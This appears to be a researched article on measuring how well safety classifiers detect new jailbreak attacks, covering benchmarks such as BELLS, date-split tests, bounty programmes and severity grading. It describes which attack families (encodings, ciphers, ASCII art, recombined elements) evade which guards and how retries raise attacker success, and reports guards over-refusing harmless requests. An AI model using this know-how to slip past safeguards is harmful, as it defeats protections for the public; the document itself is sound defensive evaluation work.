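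The ToxicChat version used the same method and lost 16 to 26 points of recall on the other two datasets, so the choice of training data mattered a great deal. The paper credits Arbiter's transfer partly to its reasoning, in which the guard generates arguments for a safe and an unsafe reading of each prompt before classifying it. Reasoning helped the ToxicChat version, but for the WildGuardMix version, ordinary training without reasoning gave almost the same F1 on Aegis 2.0 (0.82) and a higher F1 on ToxicChat (0.72, against 0.69 with reasoning).

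## How can detection of attacks not yet seen be measured?

Nobody can test a classifier on attacks that don't exist yet, so evaluators use existing attacks that the classifier wasn't trained on. These attacks vary in how new they are. Some are new only in wording, such as a paraphrase of a known role-play. Others combine known elements in a new way, such as a role-play written in a rare language. The most novel belong to a new family, built on an idea absent from the training data. A classifier that handles new wording may still miss attacks from a new family, so a claim about "unseen attacks" should state how new the tested attacks were.

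| Test | Novelty it can check | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the same requests | New wording | Low, since scripts or language models do most of the work | Techniques the tester didn't think of |
| Recombine known elements | New combinations | Low per prompt, though some results are unnatural | Ideas outside the chosen set of elements |
| Leave one family out of training | New families | One retraining per family, plus access to the training data | Families nobody has described |
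| Split prompts by date | A mixture of all three | Timestamps and months of waiting | Attacks that people kept private |
| Write private prompts after training | Any, depending on the writers | Skilled writers and labellers | Ideas the writers didn't have |

### The same requests before and after

*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) took 1,879 harmful requests from four public datasets and rewrote each with ten jailbreak techniques. The underlying requests stay the same, so any change in recall comes from the rewriting. Llama Guard 3 caught 81.6% of the plain requests and 57.5% of the rewritten ones. Recall for OpenAI's moderation service fell from 76.6% to 39.2%.

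Three techniques account for most of Llama Guard's drop in recall. It caught 2.6% of requests in a common text encoding, 4.8% in a simple cipher and 32.7% in Zulu. Every technique has the same number of prompts, so recall on the other seven must average about 76%, only five points below recall on plain requests.

The team's own guard, also called DecipherGuard, caught 94.1% of the rewritten requests, but these attacks weren't new to it. It decodes those three disguises before classifying a prompt, and the team had fine-tuned it on 940 examples of the same ten techniques. Yang and colleagues measured false alarms on 2,000 ordinary, undisguised instructions, so a guard that flagged every encoded message, harmful or not, would do well on this test. Evaluators can detect this flaw by also measuring false alarms on harmless requests rewritten in the same ways.

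### Leaving out a family

Leaving out one attack family at a time works like leaving out one dataset, except that the removed prompts share an attack idea instead of a source.

The measured detection rate for unseen attacks depends on which related attacks stay in the training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) left one type of jailbreak out of training at a time. Its classifier detected three of the missing types almost perfectly, but all three belong to a larger group called privilege escalation, so similar prompts remained in training. The paper concludes that the more distinct a jailbreak's strategy, the less likely the classifier is to detect it. A test of detection on a new group of attacks should therefore leave the whole group out of training.

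An attack family left out of training can also be easy to detect if it shares an aim with the families left in. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the missing family, with no false positives. All four families have the same aim, so the training data still contained many examples of it. Harmful prompts have far more varied aims, so a detector for them is unlikely to do as well.

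### Counting families instead of prompts

Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful prompts from ten families. Two familiar families supply 900 of them, and the classifier catches 99% of those. Eight unfamiliar families supply the other 100, and it catches 40% of each. If family $k$ has $n_k$ prompts and a recall of $r_k$, and there are $K$ families, then

$$\text{pooled recall} = \frac{\sum_k n_k r_k}{\sum_k n_k} = \frac{900 \times 0.99 + 100 \times 0.40}{1000} = 93.1\%$$

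$$\text{mean recall per family} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k = \frac{2 \times 0.99 + 8 \times 0.40}{10} = 51.8\%$$

Coverage is the number of families that reach an acceptable recall. If acceptable recall is 80%, only two of the ten pass. The 93% predicts future performance well only if future attacks come in the same proportions as the test prompts. An attacker who can choose a technique has eight that work 60% of the time against this classifier.

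Evaluators should report recall for every family and name the worst one, using the same threshold for every family and giving its false-positive rate. Each family also needs enough prompts. Here the unfamiliar families have only 12 or 13 each, and catching 5 of 12 gives a 95% interval of 19% to 68%. The lowest score is especially unreliable, because the family that ranks last has often scored below its true recall by chance. If all eight families have a true recall of 40% and 12 prompts each, the lowest measured recall will average about 21%. With 200 prompts each, it will average about 35%.

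How attacks are grouped into families can change mean recall as much as changing the classifier can. In the example, merging the eight unfamiliar families into one called "other" raises mean recall to 79%, and two of the three families pass. Splitting each familiar family into four instead gives a mean of 70%, and half the families pass. Worst-family recall stays at 40% in both cases, but merging a weak family with a strong one would raise it.

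Published groupings of jailbreaks differ. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families, with finer subdivisions. Tehabsim and colleagues used twelve, but three are versions of one persuasion attack, written by different language models, so persuasion gets a quarter of the weight in a simple mean. It is harder to pick a flattering grouping if evaluators choose the families before testing and publish results for both broad groups and individual techniques.

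The test prompts for an attack family also need to cover a variety of requests. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the public prompts for one attack all made the same request and differed mainly in the machine-generated text at the end. A detector could score well on these prompts by recognising that request, so the researchers built a new set with 850 different requests.

Adding training examples from one attack family can reduce recall on others. The MTK detector scores each prompt by comparing it with 1,600 reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the harmful references with examples resembling a particular attack, then reset the threshold. They found that detection of one family could improve while detection of others got worse, so a developer who patches one weakness has to retest every family.

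### A grid of harm and attack type

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety centre, developed a benchmark called BELLS that separates harmful content from jailbreak form. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) describes it as a grid in which requests are benign, borderline or harmful, and each can be direct or wrapped in a jailbreak. The jailbreaks come from three families: syntactic attacks alter the text, narrative attacks use stories or role-play, and generative attacks use a language model to refine the prompt. The benchmark contains 990 direct prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreak prompts.

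The BELLS score combines recall on harmful jailbreaks, recall on direct harmful requests and the false-positive rate $f$ on direct benign requests:

$$\text{BELLS score} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,r_{\text{jailbreak}} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,r_{\text{direct}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-f)$$

The paper's main table appears to have its two recall columns swapped, because its breakdown by type of harm shows LLM Guard catching almost no direct requests. With the columns corrected, the results for six systems are:

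| System | Recall, direct | Recall, jailbreaks | False positives | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.89 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.82 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.81 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.70 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.65 |

CeSIA gave six general models only a short instruction to label prompts harmful or benign, and all six scored higher than all five specialised products it tested. GPT-4 may have had a small advantage because CeSIA also used it for the first round of labelling. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard mainly detect jailbreaks, which partly explains why they miss direct requests.

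The separate rates are more useful than the combined score. A program that flagged every jailbreak template and nothing else would score 0.75, above LLM Guard, because the score omits harmless requests in jailbreak form. CeSIA's *Metrics Description* explains that there is no consensus on how a system should treat such requests, but leaving them out hides a common fault. CeSIA's research summary, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that specialised systems flagged questions in jailbreak templates even when the user wanted a recipe for hot chocolate.

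The recall on jailbreaks is also uneven across families. The harmful jailbreaks include 3,557 narrative prompts, 548 syntactic ones and only 60 generative ones. Mariaccia and colleagues adjusted the weights, but narrative attacks still make up about 70% of the score, syntactic ones 19% and generative ones 11%. A system that missed every syntactic attack and caught all the others would score 81%. LLM Guard scored close to that, at 79.9%, and caught none of the prompts in two common encodings.

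CeSIA ran these tests in early 2025. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 newer systems and found that specialised guards had caught up with general models on direct requests. Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of them with no false positives, about level with the best general model. The newer benchmark also counts harmless requests in jailbreak form as benign. Lakera Guard had the highest recall on jailbreaks, 95.3%, but flagged 81.9% of those harmless requests. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of the harmless requests.

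Among the benchmark's 13 techniques, the systems did worst on ASCII art, where text is drawn as a picture made of characters. Median recall was 11.6%, and 17 of the 19 systems caught less than half of these prompts. The other two caught more, but they also flagged most harmless requests drawn in the same way.

### Attacks that appeared later

Splitting the data by date, so that the classifier is trained on earlier prompts and tested on later ones, comes closest to what an operator faces. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

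They then retrained the detector every week on new prompts labelled by the previous week's version, treating those labels as correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut misses over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, as low as retraining with human labels. But when it started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector couldn't reach a 0.1% false-positive rate. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% when people labelled every week's prompts.

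Piet and colleagues state that these results cover attackers who don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. The dataset also repeats many attacks. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates posted on a sharing website. The team drew ten templates a day, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes, and paired each with a different harmful request. Each template appears about 39 times on average, so a prompt dated November may use a template the detector had already seen in June. Reporting recall on each template's first appearance would better measure how well the detector catches new attacks.

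Self-training can also make a detector worse at recognising a new attack. If it misses the attack, it labels the prompts benign and then learns from those labels. To find such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that looks at what a prompt does to a model:

1. Check whether the model's reply to the prompt is harmful, and stop if it isn't.
2. Separate the jailbreak wording from the harmful request inside it.
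3. Put ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, into the same wording.
4. Flag the prompt if the replies contain at least five types of harm.

On the main dataset, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful replies, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The retrained detector did better on that dataset but worse on two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from the data. Among the attacks that drew harmful replies, the detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other, while the monitor caught 51% and 79%. The monitor acts only after the model has replied, so it is better suited to discovering attacks than to blocking them.

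Evaluators who can't wait for new attacks can write their own and keep them private, as Young did. The prompts stay new only while developers can't train on them, and testing a hosted classifier means sending them to the company that runs it. If a language model writes the prompts, a related model may also be better at detecting them. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful requests, some of which another Mistral model had written. After Waibl and colleagues paraphrased the 380 machine-written requests, the small model's recall fell to 94%, while other systems' scores barely changed. They suspect that it had been responding to the other Mistral model's style.

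### Are new attacks mostly recombinations of old ones?

If most new attacks reuse known elements, developers can prepare by training classifiers on many combinations of those elements. If attackers often find wholly new ideas, recall on recombined attacks will overestimate how well a classifier detects future attacks.

The 2023 data gives some support to the first view. Piet and colleagues found that reusable jailbreaks changed gradually, and their unchanged detector still caught 94.5% in the last month at a 0.1% false-positive rate. But they excluded automated attacks, conversations with several turns and jailbreaks written for a single request. The retrained detector missed most of the prompts from the two automated attacks they tried separately. Gradual change among popular, human-written templates therefore doesn't rule out sudden change in other kinds of attack.

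Recombined attacks can also be hard to detect. BELLS-O includes prompts from a tool that combines 148 elements, such as encodings, fictional settings and changes of tense. These elements can form 10,878 different pairs and more than half a million groups of three, too many to test one by one. Meta's larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 93.1% of jailbreaks collected from the internet but only 54.3% of the tool's harmful prompts. GPT-5.2 caught 84.2% of the internet jailbreaks and 94.8% of the tool's harmful prompts, so the recombined prompts aren't harder for every system. Prompt Guard 2 probably depends more than GPT-5.2 on training on similar jailbreaks. Part of its drop may also reflect its purpose, since it is designed to detect explicit jailbreak techniques and some of the tool's changes are mild rephrasings. The 8,233 harmful prompts were built from only ten underlying requests, which makes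 the comparison less precise than their number suggests.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new idea. A person may see an unfamiliar cipher as another example of encoding, even if it looks unlike anything in the classifier's training data. For measurement, the difference from the training data matters more. An evaluator who has attacks labeled by date could list the elements in each one, then report recall separately for attacks made entirely of elements in the training data and for those with at least one new element. Much lower recall on the second group would show that training on more combinations of known elements isn't enough.

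### How quickly a classifier recovers

No classifier will catch every new attack the first time, so evaluators can also measure how much a classifier improves after someone finds an example of the attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, did this with six jailbreak strategies. For each strategy, they took one successful example, had a language model generate up to 1,000 similar prompts, and used these to update the defence. They then tested the defence on new attacks using the same strategies and on unseen variants of those strategies.

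Fine-tuning the input guard worked best. It cut attack success, averaged over three protected models, by a factor of more than 240 on the original strategies and more than 15 on the altered ones. The team reset the guard's threshold to keep its original refusal rate, so these gains didn't come simply from flagging more prompts. Without the generated examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both tests, compared with 1.3% when the team used the full set.

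The altered versions add changes such as a different cipher or an extra translation step, so the experiment measures recovery within a known strategy, not recall on a new family. Testing only the original attack can be misleading. Filters made of fixed text patterns did well on the six strategies after one example, but lost much more of their effectiveness on the altered versions than the fine-tuned guard did.

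Later experiments by Piet and colleagues show how the retraining interval affects recovery. Starting from one week of human labels, the self-trained detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly retraining, at a 0.3% false-positive rate. The unchanged detector caught 95.5%, so monthly retraining added only 0.1 percentage points. With a full month of labels at the start, weekly and monthly retraining did equally well in the final month of data.

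In practice, recovery also includes the time it takes to notice the attack. If $\lambda$ attacks succeed each day, then

$$\text{successful attacks before the fix} = \lambda\,(T_{\text{find}} + T_{\text{fix}})$$

If an attack succeeds 40 times a day and the operator takes five days to find it and two more to block it, it succeeds 280 times. Halving the time to block it would prevent 40 of those successes, and halving the time to find it would prevent 100. Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, so their results cover only the blocking stage. A full report would give both times, along with the classifier's false-positive rate after the update and its recall on the original attack, altered versions of it and older attack families.

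Fast recovery is most useful when each successful attack does little damage or an attacker needs many successful exchanges. Peng and colleagues warn that it may not be enough when a single answer can cause substantial harm. For those requests, recall on the first attempt matters more than recall after retraining.

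## What does recall say about an attacker who adapts?

Recall is an average over a fixed list of prompts. A real attacker can try again after each block and needs only one attempt to work. If the classifier has the same independent chance $r$ of flagging each attempt, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts gets past it is

$$P(\text{at least one miss}) = 1 - r^K$$

| Recall | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
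|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Each extra nine of recall, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, means an attacker needs ten times as many attempts on average to get past the classifier. The model may still refuse a prompt that the classifier misses, so the attacker's chance of getting a harmful answer is lower than these figures.

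### Why attempts aren't independent

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, apply the same formula to attacks on models, but warn that it may not hold for adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for unequal difficulty by giving each request its own unknown chance of success. Suppose 90 of 100 harmful requests never get through and the other ten each have a 10% chance per attempt. The average chance per attempt is 1%, and from that average the formula predicts that 63 requests will get through after 100 attempts at each, but only about ten will.

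Recall can overstate how well a classifier will catch an attacker who reuses what works. Suppose an attacker knows 100 techniques, and the classifier always catches 99 of them and always misses one. Recall across the techniques is 99%. But if the attacker tries each technique once, they will find the one that works, and if they then use only that one, recall on their later prompts is zero.

An input classifier will normally give the same prompt the same score, so an attacker usually gains nothing against it by resending the prompt. But the model's reply changes, so a classifier that reads replies has a new one to assess on every retry. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. With one reply per request, a language model acting as judge counted no successes. With 100 replies per request, it counted at least one success for half of the requests, although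 some replies were incoherent and every extra reply gave the judge another chance to make a mistake.

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. On one model, an attack that could draw up to 25 replies per request beat a single-reply attack by 32 points. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both attacks five replies, the first attack trailed by 50 points, partly because they had also simplified its search. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes success on at least one of $k$ attempts from success on all of them. A technique that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but almost never succeeds on all ten. One that works 98% of the time has an 82% chance of succeeding on all ten. The first measure suits an attacker who needs only one answer, and the second identifies techniques that work reliably.

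Failed attempts also leave evidence. If the operator closes an account at its fifth flag, an attacker facing 99% recall has only a 4.9% chance of getting anything past the classifier before losing the account. With 20 accounts, the chance is back to 63%. Let $c$ be the price of an attempt, $A$ the price of a new account and $m$ the number of flags an account survives. Then, roughly,

$$\text{expected cost of the first miss} = \frac{c + A/m}{1-r}$$

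At 99.9% recall and five cents an attempt, an attacker spends about $50 to get the first miss if the operator never closes accounts. If accounts cost $20 each and the operator closes them after five flags, the attacker spends about $4,050. In this example, closing accounts raises the attacker's cost more than increasing recall to 99.99% would, but it also shuts out legitimate users whose work often triggers the classifier. It doesn't stop an attacker from practising on a private copy of an openly released classifier.

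Adaptive testing has overturned the static results of many published defences, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports.

### Measuring effort and breadth

Worst-case measures start from the best attack that testers can find. Evaluators can report how much effort the first success took, how many serious breaches occurred per thousand attempts, how many different requests one technique works on, and how much harm the resulting answers could do.

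*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) measured effort by how long testers at the UK AI Security Institute took to break a system. They broke every system they tried, but the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. The success rate alone would not have shown this improvement, because it would have been 100% at both dates.

Another option is to fix the number of attempts. A tracker from the AI safety company Gray Swan measures how often hidden instructions compromise a model within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open Nvidia model. If the attacks were independent, about 0.2% and 17% of individual attacks would succeed.

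Breadth is usually measured in universal jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed harmful information. They chose this unit because their main worry is a non-expert trying to make something like a chemical weapon. Such a person needs help with many steps and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so occasionally getting a prompt past the classifier is of limited use.

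The research nonprofit FAR.AI used this unit to calculate a price. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks by combining publicly known elements and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in a domain, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had chosen.

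| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 chosen | Cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two prices, from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are statistical lower bounds on what such a search would cost if a universal jailbreak exists. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that someone has found one in GPT-5.6 Sol. The prices also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools and picks combinations at random, but on Grok 4.5 the tester's choices succeeded 12 times as often as random ones.

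The leaderboard doesn't measure adaptation either, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that change in response to the target. Their count of successful attacks is probably too low. In a check against human labels, the automated grader missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those rates held for every attack, an attack would have to succeed about 98% of the time to score 75%. The ranking of the four models is more reliable than the prices, because the counts are far apart.

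### Anthropic's two papers on Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype (red-teaming) and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

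No attacker got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, and none got more than six with detail similar to the unguarded model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no one could have deployed it.

A later, usable version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in a static, automated test, compared with 14% without classifiers. It raised refusals on production traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of red-teaming tested the prototype, so the evidence for the later version comes from the static test.

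The second paper, by Cunningham and colleagues, combined the two by red-teaming systems with low refusal rates. It counts serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that get answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from these counts and assume that discoveries are independent.

| System | Found | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | Traffic refused | Relative compute |
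|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production system is also a cascade, in which a probe passes some exchanges on to a fine-tuned language model. For those exchanges, the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the language model at 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues combined the two because the scores of a probe and a language model on jailbreak attempts were less alike than those of two language models, so each could catch attacks that the other missed.

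The saving in compute is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so. The rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by almost three-quarters from the first system to the last, but if both were equally robust, chance would still produce a result at least this favourable to the newer one about 15% of the time. The tests also differed. The four systems protected three different Claude models, and Anthropic replaced half the questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems.

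The new designs also explain less of the fall in refusals since the first paper than they seem to. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but their own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073%.

One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts doesn't mean that recall was 99.9995%, because an attempt can get past the classifier without becoming a technique that answers six questions. On a fixed set of about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the best probe used alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly 3,000 times the production system's rate of serious vulnerabilities. A participant could also halve that rate by scripting another 198,000 useless prompts. Cunningham and colleagues counted only attempts from accounts that had more than 5% of their queries refused. This excludes people who were using the free access for other things, but it could also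 exclude a tester whose attacks rarely triggered the classifier.

Measures of attacker time need the same care. The one person who found a serious vulnerability in the production system reported spending 30 hours on it, but that figure leaves out the time spent by everyone who failed. All participants together spent about 1,736 hours, which gives a rate of one success per 1,736 hours. With only one success, the 95% interval runs from about 310 to 69,000 hours per success.

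### What a bounty programme can show

A successful attack in a bounty programme proves that a weakness exists, possibly one that no test set would include. During the first programme, a participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user. Scoring the classifier on stored prompts would not have revealed the error.

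Failing to find a jailbreak is much weaker evidence. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak in the production system, but by the rule of three, 1,736 hours without one is still compatible with a rate of one every 580 hours, or about 15 weeks of full-time work by one participant.

That bound only covers people like the participants, and it can underestimate what a skilled team could do. In the bounty test of the two-stage cascade, no attack got the system to answer all the questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in that system, using substantial effort and automated tools.

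Rewards also affect a bounty's results. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top payment to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, which gave people less reason to report partial successes. Someone who could earn more by selling or using a technique might not report it. But participants got free access and could fail thousands of times, while a real attacker would have to pay and might lose the account. A bounty can therefore make a system look weaker or stronger than it would be in use. Its report should give the rewards, the participants' experience, the total hours and the rules on access alongside the number of successes.

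### Which misses matter most

Recall counts every miss equally, however serious the jailbreak. In July 2026, after the dispute over the Fable 5 bypass, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The grade depends on four factors: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could obtain it. A technique that scores zero on the first factor is graded CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower.

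In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar draft called the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It is meant to give developers a common way to decide which vulnerabilities need attention, according to Kumari, in *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the four scores:

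| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, with no redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person must steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

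The first two scores measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood. Their sum gives a rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how much the other scores can change the result. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

Severity can reverse a ranking based on recall. Suppose Classifier E misses 20 of 1,000 attacks, and all 20 are CJS-1. Classifier F misses five, four CJS-1 and one CJS-4, so it has the higher recall, 99.5% against 98.0%. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a CJS-4 miss is 125 times as bad as a CJS-1 miss, so E's misses total 20 units of harm and F's total 129. Adding up the level numbers instead would give 20 for E and 8 for F, which wrongly favours F.

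These grades describe techniques, so evaluators can't attach them to benchmark prompts in advance. For each miss, they have to find out what else the same technique unlocks. The grades also go out of date. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have scored high just before then, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

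Both drafts compare a jailbreak with what attackers can already get, which for the Forum includes other language models with weaker safeguards. Timm and colleagues found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at about $24 each. If a capable model is that easy to break, a serious failure in a competitor's safeguards could score zero for severity because attackers have an alternative. That score is a fair estimate of the extra harm from one jailbreak but a poor measure of the classifier. If every developer reasoned this way, none would have to fix anything. A classifier's evaluation should therefore report the raw misses as well as their severity.

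### Is there always a prompt that gets through?

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published the argument in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2026.

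1. Treat a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it.
2. The supply of harmful prompts is infinite, because adding harmless text to one makes a new one.
3. For any number $n$, programs of length $n$ or less can output only finitely many prompts. Infinitely many harmful prompts therefore need a longer program.
4. Suppose the checker could verify, for some harmful prompt, that it needs a program longer than $n$. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found that one, and output the prompt.
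5. For large $n$, that search program is itself shorter than $n$, which contradicts what the checker verified. Some true statements about harmful prompts are therefore beyond the checker.

Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy, and extends the argument to real systems that accept prompts of limited length. The proof doesn't establish this, because the statements that the checker can't verify concern the length of the program needed to produce a prompt, and a classifier can flag a prompt as harmful without knowing that length. A classifier that flags every prompt would miss no harmful ones, so a proof that some must get past has to assume that the classifier lets legitimate users through, and this proof doesn't use that condition. The conclusion is still very likely true of classifiers that do let legitimate users through, and the best evidence is that testers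 keep breaking them.

Even if the theorem is accepted as stated, it doesn't limit measured recall. It concerns only whether an evading prompt exists, so it holds whether a classifier misses one prompt in a trillion or one in three. A perfect score on a test set doesn't contradict it, since the set may not include the prompts that evade the classifier. The proof doesn't provide a way to find those prompts, and Vassilev expects that updating guardrails with newly discovered attacks will make them harder to find. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Vassilev's practical aim is for new exploits to require more resources than attackers have. An evaluator can test progress towards that aim by recording the resources used to find each successful attack, including those used on failed attempts, and comparing the figure before and after each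 update.
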